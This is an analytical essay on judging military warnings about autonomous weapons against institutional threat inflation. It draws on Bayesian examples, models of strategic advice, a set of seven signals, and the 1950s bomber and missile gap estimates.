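# Telling Real Military AI Warnings from Institutional Threat Inflation

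## What defense institutions warn about, and why the warnings are hard to judge

Armed forces, defense departments and military intelligence agencies tell legislators and the public what dangers a country faces, and they gain money and authority when people believe them. They now regularly warn about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human control once switched on. In September 2026 General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the most senior American officer, told an air and space conference to assume that autonomous systems will hunt US formations from now on (Harper, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*, 2026).

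A listener could take that as sound advice. During the war with Iran earlier in the year, Iranian forces attacked American positions with missiles and drones, and in March a militia backed by Iran sent small first-person-view drones against an American base in Iraq, according to Task & Purpose (2026), a military news site. A pilot normally steers such a drone through its camera, so the attack is better evidence about cheap drones than about autonomous ones. The listener could also take the warning as a sales pitch. In April Caine had called autonomous weapons a "key and essential" part of future American warfare, as Defense One reported in *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare* (2026). Caine's *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026) went to Senate appropriators in July, alongside a Pentagon request for extra money. Both readings can be right, because an officer who wants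 more drones may still be correct that the other side's drones are dangerous.

### Inflation and underestimation

When a sales pitch overstates a danger, political scientists call it threat inflation. *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear* (Thrall and Cramer, 2009) gives the standard definition, which is creating concern about a danger "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify".

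A warning can fit that definition without containing a lie. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* gives the example of someone who warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories are true, but the speaker leaves out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire. Officials often exaggerate this way, by describing a worst case without its probability. In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025) prefers a narrower usage, in which inflation means knowing exaggeration and a sincere appeal to fear counts as "threat emphasis". Rosenberg concedes that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions. That is a good reason to keep the broader definition, which a listener can at least try to apply to the words alone.

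The broader definition appeals to "disinterested analysis", which nobody can observe. Most people who see the secret evidence work for an institution with something at stake. The critics have commitments too. The Cato Institute, for example, is a libertarian think tank that has long wanted a smaller American military role. Thrall and Cramer admit that many scholars find the definition imperfect, and they explain how realists, who explain state behavior by power and uncertainty, would object to it. Realists would argue that evidence about a threat always allows several interpretations, and that which of them were implausible at a given moment is "most often unknowable". They would say, for example, that no leader could have been certain, even with inspectors on the ground, that Iraq had no banned weapons hidden somewhere. On this view, most of what looks like inflation is disagreement about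 worst cases, judged in hindsight.

The objection is strong against judgments about an adversary's intentions, and against close calls generally. It is weaker when a warning contains a definite claim and the record shows what officials knew when they made it. A critic can notice that a speaker left out doubts in the underlying intelligence without knowing the correct estimate. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, called the case for invading Iraq "greatly exaggerated" little more than a year after the invasion.

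Whether a warning is inflated also depends on the evidence available at the time, not on how things turned out. The physicists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb feared that Germany was building one. Their warning was false, since Hitler had decided against a crash program by June 1942, but it was not inflated. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’*, a 2022 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that is critical of talk of races, still judges that the physicists were right to press ahead given how little they could know.

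Threat underestimation is the opposite error, in which officials are less concerned than the evidence available at the time warranted. Even critics of alarm accept that it happens. *The Dangers of Alarmism* acknowledges that governments underestimated Hitler's Germany before the war and, to some degree, Japan's willingness to take risks. It suggests that the memory of those mistakes contributed to the exaggerations after 1945.

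Rosenberg argues that appearing to understate a threat can hurt a politician far more than overstating it, and an agency that spends too little on a danger has more to fear than one that spends too much. One exception came in a 2012 debate, when President Obama mocked Mitt Romney for naming Russia as America's biggest geopolitical threat. Romney's remark hurt him politically, though Russia annexed Crimea two years later.

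### The kinds of warning

Warnings about autonomous systems contain different claims, which need different evidence. An adversary warning is a claim that another state or group has a dangerous capability or soon will. Battlefield wreckage, intercepted orders, or reports from an ongoing war can support it.

An own-system warning is a claim that one's own autonomous systems may fail, escalate a conflict or escape control. The evidence for it comes from tests and accidents. *Policy Roundtable* (2020), by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, described several ways this could happen. An enemy might corrupt the data that a system learns from. Software that works in one setting may fail in another, or fit badly with older equipment. Operators may also develop automation bias, trusting the machine so much that they stop looking for its mistakes.

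Officials also warn that their own side is behind and needs money. DefenseScoop reported that Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard, deputy commander of the US military command that defends North America, said of countering drone swarms that "we're not there yet" and pointed to shortages of detection equipment and weapons. To establish this kind of claim, an official has to compare what the force has with what it would face, and give some reason to think the money would close the gap.

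Speakers often run these claims together. Here is an invented example, from an imaginary general at an imaginary hearing:

> Our rivals are fielding drone swarms that choose their own targets. Our drones still get lost when jammed, and a single error could start a fight nobody ordered. Congress must double the autonomy budget this year.

Suppose the general then plays a genuine video of a rival's swarm destroying a row of trucks. The video is good evidence for the first sentence but irrelevant to the second. It gives little support to the third, because it doesn't show whether American forces are behind or whether they should counter a swarm with another swarm or with jammers, guns and nets. After watching the video, a committee may not judge the three sentences separately.

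The second sentence even gives reason to doubt the other two. If American drones lose their way under jamming, the rival's drones may well do the same, which makes the swarm less frightening. And if the drones are unreliable, it might make sense to pay for more testing before buying more of them.

Real statements also mix warnings with appeals for support, though less crudely. In *Statement by Major General Steven M. Marks*, Marks (2026) addressed the Senate Armed Services Committee as director of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon office that took over the Replicator drone program in late 2025. Marks began with the "critical" funding the office was already using, then described adversaries quickly fielding autonomous systems, and ended by asking for the committee's continued support. The main evidence was Rubicon, a Russian drone unit that, according to open-source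 reporting, has its own procurement and training and hunts artillery and supply points behind Ukrainian lines. This evidence is specific, and outsiders can investigate it. But Marks concluded from it that the advantage goes to whoever organizes for autonomous warfare, which is also the argument for having DAWG. Even if Marks described Rubicon accurately, DAWG could still be a poor use of money.

### Motive and truth

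An institution can have a motive to exaggerate a threat without having exaggerated it. Warnings that serve the institution issuing them are sometimes true and sometimes false, and so are warnings that don't.

| | The warning is true | The warning is false |
|---|---|---|
| Self-serving | An office that sells its budget on drone attacks warns of an attack, and the attack comes | General Clay's cable of 1948 |
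| Not self-serving | A program manager reports a dangerous fault in the manager's own drone, and testers confirm it | The physicists' fear of a German atomic bomb |

The two left-hand entries are invented. Lucius Clay, who commanded American forces in Berlin, sent a cable warning that war in Europe could come with "dramatic suddenness". According to a separate Cato Institute history of threat inflation, he admitted years later that his superiors had requested the cable, at a time when the Truman administration wanted Congress to fund the Cold War and nothing in Moscow's posture pointed to an attack.

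People who argue about military warnings often confuse the rows of this table. Skeptics treat a warning as refuted once they show that the Pentagon profits from it, while supporters treat it as confirmed once they show that a general sincerely believes it. Sincerity is weak support, because honest people misjudge threats in predictable ways. Thrall and Cramer describe "motivated" biases, which let leaders who look self-serving believe in good faith that they are acting for the country. *The Damocles Delusion* reports that people who feel powerful tend to judge threats by intuition, and so see more of them. Its evidence includes experiments in the United States and China and a large text analysis of what American foreign policy elites wrote during the Cold War. If the finding is right, a strong military could exaggerate dangers even when it isn't seeking a bigger budget.

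A source's motive is also hidden, but its stake, meaning what it gains or loses if people believe it, is usually public. The seven signals in a workable test, including stake, are therefore all things a listener can look for when the warning is made.

### How a threat claim becomes money

The textbook process starts with an intelligence estimate. The most formal kind in the United States is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgment by the intelligence agencies in which any agency may record its dissent. The defense department draws on such judgments to justify its share of the president's budget request to Congress.

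Congress then sets defense policy through authorization, in the yearly National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), and provides the money through a separate step, appropriation. It can also use the NDAA to get information. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described using the fiscal 2026 act to make the Pentagon set up a working group on American industry's capacity to build small drones.

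Congress can also fund defense outside this yearly cycle. A supplemental request, like the one Caine testified on in July, is for extra money partway through the year. Reconciliation is a special budget procedure that lets a bill pass the Senate by simple majority, so one party can fund defense without votes from the other. DAWG was already spending reconciliation money when Marks testified.

At each step, someone can check the claim, but caveats can also get lost. Analysts might estimate that a capability is "probably" five years away, with one agency dissenting. By the time an official repeats the estimate at a hearing, both the "probably" and the dissent may be gone.

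*Alarums and Excursions* argues that officials usually settle on a policy first and find the danger afterwards, so that threat estimates are "more servants of policy preferences than their cause". Politics makes this easier, because a weapons program brings large benefits to a few organizations and costs each taxpayer very little. Hardly anyone outside those organizations therefore has reason to study the threat behind the program, and few outsiders could afford the satellites needed to do so.

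Sources disagree about how often alarm succeeds. Rosenberg says that such appeals often worked, and cites President Truman, who in 1947 followed a senator's reported advice to "scare the hell out of the American people" and got the money he wanted for Greece and Türkiye. *Alarums and Excursions* says that alarm rarely works, because power in Washington is so divided, and that failure mostly leads to louder alarm. Rosenberg's examples are famous successes, which are unlikely to be typical, so the two accounts may disagree less than they seem to.

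### Why software is harder to count than bombers

Analysts can count the bombers in a photograph of an airfield. They may get the total wrong, but there is a definite number to find. They can't tell from an aerial photograph what software a drone carries. Two drones with the same airframe may differ completely in what they can do once the radio link fails, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight.

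In an essay for the roundtable that Horowitz and colleagues introduced, Missy Cummings, an engineer then at Duke University, argued that a state can pretend to have advanced AI rather easily. During the Cold War, ships at sea and in foreign ports gave visible proof of naval strength, but claims of superior AI come with no comparable proof. A demonstration may look autonomous while people out of sight do the work. Companies had already tried this by having employees pose as scheduling chatbots or type supposedly automatic transcripts of calls. A military that did the same could gain prestige, and its rivals might spend heavily to match something that does not exist. Cummings compared this to balloons that imitate incoming missiles and draw off scarce interceptors, and urged governments to learn to detect false claims while developing their own AI.

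Even an honest demonstration proves less than it seems to, because performance depends on conditions. Cummings showed an image-recognition system simulated pictures of a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck. The system named the vehicles correctly in ordinary poses, but when they sat at odd angles, its answers included a punching bag, a parachute and a bobsled. A drone that finds every target on a clear test range could do much worse in smoke or against a truck hidden under netting, and an observer at the range would have no way to tell.

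Cummings's view of what AI could do now looks too pessimistic. In 2020 she found very few fielded military systems that relied on it and doubted that it could cope with war at all. By September 2026, Harper reported, Caine was describing drones in Ukraine that use computer vision to keep flying at a target after their link is cut. The point about verification does not depend on her forecast. Better software probably strengthens it, because a staged demonstration is harder to spot when a real one would look much the same.

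Militaries also have work to do between acquiring AI software and fighting with it. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), whose author served as an Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones to examine the barriers that slow the US military's adoption of AI, and expects physical autonomous systems to be among the harder cases. Rival militaries presumably face barriers of their own, so a count of what their laboratories can demonstrate will tend to overstate what their units can use.

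Institutions can also underestimate a threat. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a common cycle in how people judge applications of a technology. In an early "hype period", they think an application works better than it does. Sometimes a "trust gap" follows, when the application has improved and they have not noticed. Horowitz is writing mainly about how militaries judge tools they might use themselves. An intelligence agency judging a rival's drones can make the same mistakes, and it has less information. Its most recent evidence may be a disappointing performance it watched two years ago.

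## What a warning from an interested source can prove

When an agency benefits from alarm, how far a listener should believe its warning depends on how much more often the agency warns when a danger is real than when it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, uses those two rates to update the listener's earlier estimate of how likely the danger is.

### A worked example

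All the rates in this example are invented. Imagine 1,000 possible threats, of which 200 are real, so the chance that any one of them is real starts at 20%. An agency that would get money for countering them warns about 95% of the real threats and 60% of the unreal ones. That makes 190 sound warnings and 480 false alarms. A legislator who hears one of these 670 warnings should put the chance that the threat is real at 28%:

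> (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.19 / 0.67 = 28%

A warning from the agency raises the chance that a threat is real by only eight percentage points, from 20% to 28%. The agency's silence is more informative. The agency gives no warning about 330 of the threats, and only 10 of those are real, so silence lowers the chance from 20% to 3%.

A source may instead stand to lose by warning, as when a program manager reports a fault in their own drone. Suppose such a source warns in 50% of real cases and 2% of unreal ones. It gives 100 sound warnings and 16 false alarms, so a warning raises the chance that the threat is real to 86%, which makes it much better evidence than a warning from the agency. But the source is worse than the agency at alerting people to real threats, since it misses half of them, and its silence lowers the chance only to 11%.

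The results move a good deal when the invented rates change:

| Source | Starting chance | Warns if real | Warns if unreal | Chance after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gains by warning | 20% | 95% | 60% | 28% |
| | 20% | 95% | 30% | 44% |
| | 20% | 95% | 10% | 70% |
| | 20% | 95% | 95% | 20% |
| | 5% | 95% | 60% | 8% |
| | 50% | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Loses by warning | 20% | 50% | 2% | 86% |
| | 20% | 50% | 10% | 56% |
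| | 5% | 50% | 2% | 57% |

How much a warning proves depends mostly on the source's false-alarm rate. Even if the agency caught every real threat instead of 95% of them, its warning would mean only a 29% chance that the threat was real. A warning against interest is strong evidence but far from proof. The 86% probability falls to 56% if the source raises a false alarm one time in ten rather than one in fifty, and few sources have warned often enough for anyone to tell those rates apart.

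Whether 28% is enough to act on depends on what is at risk. A precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent is worth buying whenever the chance of that loss is above 10%. The legislators in the example should have bought such a precaution at 20%, before the agency spoke. The agency's warning therefore doesn't change their decision, but its silence would, because silence lowers the chance to 3%.

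### Three models of interested advice

Calvert (1985) studied how a rational decision-maker should use advice that is hard to get and sometimes wrong. Calvert showed that, under certain reasonable conditions, the decision-maker should seek advice that leans the way they already lean, even if neutral advice is no harder to get. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. When an adviser who nearly always favors force recommends against an attack, the leader learns that something is badly wrong with the plan. The same recommendation from a neutral adviser would be weaker evidence of a serious problem.

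This habit can make a mistaken belief last a long time, because advice from like-minded people will usually confirm what the listener already thinks (Suen, 2004, *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*). The agency in the example warns in 67% of all cases, so a worried committee that consults only that agency will usually hear that it was right to worry.

In defense politics, Calvert's result is most likely to fail when the listener doesn't know which way the adviser leans. *Learning and signalling by advisor selection* (Letterie and Swank, 1997) extends the model to a policy maker who also needs parliament's approval. If the policy maker only wants information, the best adviser shares the policy maker's own leaning. If parliament is skeptical enough, the policy maker does better to pick someone closer to parliament's view, because parliament will find that adviser's support more convincing.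 Everyone in the model knows where the adviser stands, so parliament isn't fooled, but real legislators often don't know. Benjamin Friedman, who wrote the Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, notes that some nominally independent defense experts also work as paid consultants to contractors, and that others hope to.

Calvert's decision-maker gets simple advice for or against. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much detail an adviser can convey when the adviser and the decision-maker want somewhat different things. In their model, an informed adviser sends a message that the decision-maker can't verify and that doesn't itself affect either side's payoff, which economists call cheap talk. The decision-maker then takes an action that affects both. They found that the adviser never reports the exact truth, only a range that contains it, and that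 the ranges can be narrower when the two sides' preferences are closer.

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives a simple version that fits a budget request. The severity of a threat is a number from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Legislators want spending to equal the severity, while the agency wants it to be higher by a fixed amount, say 0.1. The agency can't credibly report the exact severity, because if legislators believed its number, it would add 0.1. But it can credibly say "low" when the severity is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. Legislators then spend the middle of each range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". At a severity of exactly 0.3, the agency wants 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so it gains nothing by misreporting.

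If the agency wants only 0.05 too much, it can use three grades, with boundaries near 0.13 and 0.47. If it wants at least 0.25 too much, nothing it says is informative. Each grade is wider than the one below it by four times the bias, so a biased agency can be fairly precise when it reassures but has to be vague when it raises an alarm.

An agency that wants the largest possible budget regardless of the truth can't credibly say how large a single threat is, but it may be able to say credibly which of two threats is worse. Wolitzky's example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, is a seller with two goods whose values the buyer doesn't know. If the seller says only which one is better, the chance of a sale rises from one half to two thirds, and both sides gain. The seller has no reason to lie because either sale pays the same. An agency that would rather buy drones than jammers does have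 a reason to lie, and Wolitzky doubts that such comparisons stay honest when the speaker has even a small preference between the options.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range and models in which people can withhold information but can't lie at the other. Sworn testimony with numbers in it is presumably somewhere between. Crawford and Sobel's weaker assumption is that the receiver corrects for the sender's bias. Friedman argues that members of Congress typically join the defense committees because of a base or factory at home. Such members have little reason to correct for a bias they share.

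Legislators can also check up on an agency. *Bureaucratic Expertise versus Legislative Authority* (Bendor, Taylor and Van Gaalen, 1985) includes such monitoring in a model of budgeting. *Formal Models of Legislative/Administrative Interaction* (Gill, 1995) explains the model with the example of a member of Congress who can find out what a tank should cost but must rely on the Defense Department to learn how much security it adds. In the model, the agency submits a price schedule and decides how much to deceive, legislators decide how much to spend on monitoring, and the agency suffers a penalty if they catch it.

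Bendor and colleagues found that, under plausible conditions, an agency will overstate the costs of its programs and understate their benefits. The agency gains from this when legislators feel they can't do without the product. Suppose Congress insists on being able to hold a certain road. If the Army says that one tank company can hold it, Congress buys one, and if the Army says it takes two, Congress buys two. Exaggerating the enemy has the same effect, because each company then appears to provide less security. But if Congress would give up the road once the price doubled, the Army would lose by exaggerating. So the model doesn't predict that every agency always exaggerates.

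Even imperfect monitoring reduced deception in the model. Keeping a cautious agency chief unsure about the penalty, or about how much legislators wanted the program, also reduced it, though Gill reports that some cautious chiefs responded by deceiving more. These results depend on a penalty for deception, which is the assumption most likely to fail in defense. Gill notes that the penalty is undefined in the model, except that it is painful and is not a budget cut. Because understating a threat can hurt officials more than overstating it, as Rosenberg argues, an auditor may prove that a threat was exaggerated without anyone being punished.

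### Why institutions inflate or miss threats

Friedman expects the government's errors to depend on who gains and who loses money from a response. When a few groups benefit and the costs are spread widely, as with weapons programs, the government will probably overreact. When a few groups would bear the costs and everyone would benefit, it may hardly react at all. Debate is best when the benefits and the costs both fall on organized groups, because each side then has a reason to expose the other's exaggerations.

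This theory also explains missed threats. Military services promote people who are good at the current way of fighting, so leaders have little wish to publicize a danger that calls for a different one. Friedman's example is the US Army's difficulty with counterinsurgency. To adapt the worked example to such a case, suppose an agency warns about only 30% of the real threats that would upset its plans, and 5% of the unreal ones. Its silence then lowers the chance that a threat is real from 20% to about 16%, not to 3%, so a legislator who took the silence as reassurance would be seriously mistaken.

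Other scholars put more weight on honest error. Robert Jervis, who contributed a chapter to Thrall and Cramer's volume, studied how leaders and analysts misread other states. He argued that people fit ambiguous evidence to what they already believe. This is usually sensible, since one odd report shouldn't overturn a well-supported view, but it means that a wrong belief can survive a lot of contrary evidence. Richard Betts argued in a 1978 article that intelligence failures are inevitable, partly because the obvious fixes create other problems. If an agency lowers its threshold for warning so that it misses less, it will raise more false alarms, and its audience will stop listening. An honest agency that fears surprise attack could therefore have the 95% and 60% warning rates in the worked example.

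Friedman thinks scholars diagnose honest error too often. This diagnosis lets them look useful by offering to correct leaders' mistakes, and the remedies it suggests don't offend powerful people. Dishonesty also gets less study because it is hidden. These are fair reasons to be suspicious of the scholars, but they don't show that officials in any particular case were dishonest.

A single warning will seldom show which of these accounts is right. Over many warnings, honest error should produce mistakes in both directions, including some that hurt the institution's budget. If Friedman is right, the institution will tend to exaggerate threats that its existing weapons are suited to and miss threats that they aren't. The right check depends on the cause, because penalties for deception won't correct sincere mistakes, and better training for analysts won't stop their superiors from dropping the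 caveats.

Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, and R. P. Eddy approached the problem from the other side in *Warnings* (2017), a book about sound warnings that people in authority ignored. Their cases include Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and Bernard Madoff's fraud. They call the people who gave such warnings Cassandras, and they offer a checklist for recognizing the next one under four headings:

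- The warning: whether it describes something that has never happened before or seems outlandish, whether it goes against an expert consensus, and whether a response is available.
- The decision-makers: whether responsibility is spread among many people, whether their agenda is already full, whether they can follow the technical argument, and whether they dislike the remedy on ideological grounds.
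- The person warning: whether they are a proven expert, argue from data, question received opinion and feel personally responsible. Clarke and Eddy found that many were also anxious or abrasive.
- The critics: whether they have money or careers invested in the old view, lack expertise, demand more certainty than the subject allows, or say that the problem can wait.

Clarke and Eddy chose their main cases after they knew the outcomes. Perhaps most vindicated Cassandras were anxious experts with data, but a great many people who warned of disasters that never came may have been too. Without counting those failed warnings, nobody can say how much any item on the checklist raises the chance that a warning is sound. The book's later chapters provide a fairer test, though with few cases, by applying the checklist to warnings that were unresolved in 2017, including ones about pandemics and artificial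 intelligence. The checklist also fits lone experts better than departments with budgets. Its most useful item for judging defense claims may be the one about the critics' investments, because people who dismiss a threat can have a stake too.

### The seven signals

The seven signals come from the models and theories above, and they need testing against the historical record. They overlap, so a listener shouldn't simply add them up. For instance, a rival agency's dissent bears on two of them.

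| Signal | Question | Counts for the warning | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | What does the source gain or lose in money, authority or reputation if people believe it? | The source loses | The source gains |
| Agreement among rivals | Do institutions with competing interests separately reach the same judgment? | A rival that would lose money agrees | Only those who would benefit see the threat |
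| Checkable claim | Could an outsider find out that the claim is false, and by when? | It gives a number, place or date | It says only that something "could" happen "soon" |
| Observed evidence | Has anyone recorded the adversary or the system doing this? | Wreckage, test logs, repeated use | Inference from budgets, patents or what is technically possible |
| Expert dissent | Do people who know the evidence and the technology disagree? | They are free to object, and object only to details | Those closest to the evidence reject the main claim |
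| Fit of remedy | Would the money or authority requested reduce this danger? | The source has compared it with cheaper options | The source wanted the same thing before the threat appeared |
| Revision | Does the source change its claims when the evidence changes? | It has lowered estimates before | A deadline passes and it sets another |

A large stake weakens a warning but doesn't refute it. In the worked example, even the agency's warning raised the chance a little. An institution can disguise its stake by having someone else speak. According to Friedman, contractors are too obviously biased to be convincing, so they sponsor studies by nominally independent analysts. An agency could also appear to make a sacrifice by offering up a program it already meant to cancel.

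Agreement between rivals is stronger evidence when they judge a threat separately. If two agencies with the invented rates of 95% and 60% do so and both warn, the chance that the threat is real rises to 39%. If one copied the other, it stays at 28%. Agreement also counts for more when it comes from a rival with something to lose. Disagreements can be informative too. During the missile gap dispute, for example, the Army's and Navy's estimates of Soviet missiles were far lower than the Air Force's. But rivals can fake agreement by making a bargain. Friedman notes that since the Kennedy administration each service has received about the same share of the defense budget every year, so the services gain more by enlarging the total than by disputing each other's claims about threats. Consulting more advisers does not always help, either. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani,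 2025) describes cases in which a leader does best to drop a loyal adviser because that keeps a better-informed, more biased one truthful.

When outsiders can test a warning's claims, lying becomes risky, and listeners can start to draw conclusions from what the speaker leaves out. Secrecy undermines that inference because it gives officials an innocent reason to leave things out. An institution can also be precise about the wrong thing, such as a drone's range when the dispute is over its software, or date its prediction so far ahead that everyone involved will have retired before anyone can check it.

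Observed evidence matters because claims about what an adversary could do sound much the same whether or not the threat is real, since almost anything is possible with enough time. An interested source usually misleads by choosing which evidence to show. A video of one successful strike may be genuine, but the listener also needs to know how many strikes failed. A warning about autonomous weapons also needs evidence that software chose the target.

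Dissent is useful only if experts can express it without risking their careers. Friedman argues that many think tank analysts avoid questioning whether a threat is serious because they hope for government jobs or contracts. Their silence is therefore weak evidence that they agree. An institution can also pick experts who share its view or leave dissent out of the public summary. Dissenters need scrutiny too. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007) models an adviser whose opinion differs from the decision-maker's. This adviser works harder to find information but reveals less of it. Even so, in the model, the decision-maker should choose an adviser who disagrees at least somewhat.

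The remedy an agency proposes is often better evidence of why it made the request than of how serious the threat is. If a general describes a real swarm of enemy drones and then asks for a bomber, the committee should suspect that the general wanted the bomber before the drones appeared. An agency can make an old program seem to fit a new threat by renaming it, so it helps to check what the agency requested two or three years earlier.

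The result of the worked example depended mostly on the false-alarm rate, and revision is the signal that comes closest to measuring it. An agency that has publicly withdrawn some of its warnings gives listeners a record from which to estimate how often it is wrong. An agency that has never withdrawn any may be very accurate, or it may warn about everything. Downward revisions can also be self-serving, since, as Friedman observes, an administration that wants money for a new threat may play down an old one. The most convincing revisions are therefore those that harm the source's own interests.

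## The bomber gap and the missile gap, 1955 to 1961

Between 1955 and 1961, many American officials came to believe that the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in long-range nuclear forces, first in jet bombers (the bomber gap) and then in intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs (the missile gap). Both times, the Soviet force turned out to be a fraction of the size predicted. The government has since declassified many of the estimates along with their dissents, so anyone can compare how each military service interpreted the same evidence. People who doubt that the United States is losing an AI race now often cite these two episodes.

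### Counting bombers at an air show

The Bison was a Soviet four-engine jet bomber that appeared nearly equal to the American B-52. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of how analysts understood Soviet strategy in the 1950s, Soviet pilots at the 1955 Aviation Day display in Moscow flew what seem to have been the same ten Bisons around the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20. Because some of any air force's planes are always out of service, analysts took 20 in the air to mean up to 40 in the inventory, when probably only ten had been built.

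A force of 40 would have meant that Soviet factories were already building Bisons in large numbers, and analysts based their forecasts on that output. In 1954 they had expected the Soviets to have about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959. By November 1957 they expected 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960.

The projection also rested on a guess about Soviet plans. In a joint estimate of March 1956, which the CIA history reprints, analysts reasoned that the Soviets would put substantial effort into building bombers because they would have to rely mainly on aircraft for long-range nuclear attack through 1959. The analysts admitted that the Soviets might prefer to concentrate on missiles, and wrote that they could not be confident about the 1959 force. The Soviets did prefer missiles. They built fewer than 100 Bisons in all, and their air force kept about 100 Bears, a propeller-driven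 heavy bomber.

John Eisenhower, the president's son and a White House aide, recorded the services' disagreement over the 1957 figures in *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*. The Air Force held that 400 to 600 counted only bombers, so the total with tankers would be higher. The Navy favored the bottom of the range. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures were too high.

| Estimate | Year forecast | Main text | Army | Navy | Air Force | Later figure |
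|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1957 | 1960 | 400–600 | Lower (no number given) | 400 | 400–600, plus tankers | About 135 |
| February 1960 | Mid-1963 | 130 | 75 | 130 | 200 | Probably 150–200 |

The figure of 135 is the agencies' own estimate by early 1960. The last figure is a rough inference from the CIA history's totals for Bisons and Bears.

In the spring and summer of 1956, Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, chaired hearings on air power. Air Force generals testified that the Soviets would be ahead in long-range bombers within a few years. One of them was Curtis LeMay, whose Strategic Air Command ran the American bomber force. Congress then gave the Air Force about $900 million more for fiscal 1957 than President Eisenhower had requested.

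The U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, began flying over the Soviet Union that July. According to *Metz, France*, a historical account of the flights, its cameras found no Bisons at any of nine long-range bomber bases, and the White House used this evidence to refuse Air Force requests for still more B-52s. Yet the forecast of 400 to 600 came sixteen months later. Photographs of nine bases could not show what bombers were at the others, or how many factories would build by 1960. The agencies were also slow to publish a correction. In the CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*, analysts thought they could probably get immediate agreement on fewer than 50 Bisons and 50 Bears in operational units. They preferred to wait several months for better evidence, partly because they didn't want to publish one corrected number out of context. The 1958 estimate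 cut the forecast for 1960 to between 100 and 200.

### Missiles that nobody had seen

In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful ICBM test. The Soviets launched two Sputnik satellites from the same test range that autumn. In December the CIA and the other intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet ICBM program had an extremely high priority and might be a crash effort (CIA, 1957). They expected up to 10 prototype missiles to be ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They estimated that the Soviets could have 100 missiles about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years.

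The analysts had picked 500 as an arbitrary definition of a "substantial" force, not from evidence about Soviet plans. They were more explicit in a footnote to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* of August 1958, where they explained that 100 and 500 were arbitrary numbers meant to give some measure of Soviet capacity. In the same estimate, they acknowledged having no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy ICBMs. John Eisenhower's memorandum summarizing a later estimate keeps the word "could" but has no warning that the 500 was arbitrary. In 1959 Neil McElroy, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress that the Soviets could have three times as many missiles as the United States in the near future.

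The Gaither report added to the alarm. President Eisenhower had asked a panel of outside experts, first led by Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation, to study whether the country should build shelters against nuclear attack. The panel widened its study to all of nuclear defense and reported in November 1957, days after the second Sputnik. It warned that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to attack with ICBMs while American bombers were still almost completely vulnerable on their bases. It proposed dispersing the bombers, keeping more of them on alert, raising the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, and building fallout shelters across the country. These measures would have cost about $44 billion over five years, more than half of it for shelters. Eisenhower rejected most of them, but newspapers had published the report's gloomiest conclusions by December.

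Over the next two years, the Soviets tested fewer missiles than American analysts had expected. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a panel of engineers and officers under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft met in November 1958, when it counted 10 tests so far and expected 20 to 30 more by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15 more. The panel concluded that the Soviet program was "deliberate" rather than a crash effort, but still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles operational by late 1962.

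By then the agencies were forecasting launchers, since a missile without one is of little immediate use. For the CIA's February 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, analysts calculated that the Soviets would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers in mid-1961 to cripple American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They saw no sign of the crash program this would take, and forecast 140 to 200. According to Parkinson and Potter, the forecasts assumed one working factory at the low end and two at the high end. Nobody had identified a launch site away from the test ranges.

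In August 1960 the agencies could not agree on one forecast, so the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three illustrative programs and recorded which agency favored each. A later CIA paper, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), gives the numbers these choices implied for mid-1961. In June 1961 the next estimate, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, put the current force at 50 to 100 launchers, although the analysts still could not confirm any operational site. They wrote that the figure rested mainly on "our sense of the tempo of the program" and on a judgment about how much they had probably missed.

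Satellite photographs from that summer showed that ICBM complexes were under construction and that many suspected sites were empty. In September the agencies cut the figure to 10 to 25 launchers, in the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Estimate | Date forecast | Main text | Army and Navy | Air Force | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Mid-1961 | 140–200 | About 140 | 185 | 4 |
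| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 (CIA) | 50 | 200 | 4 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50–100 | "A few" | At least 120 | 4 |
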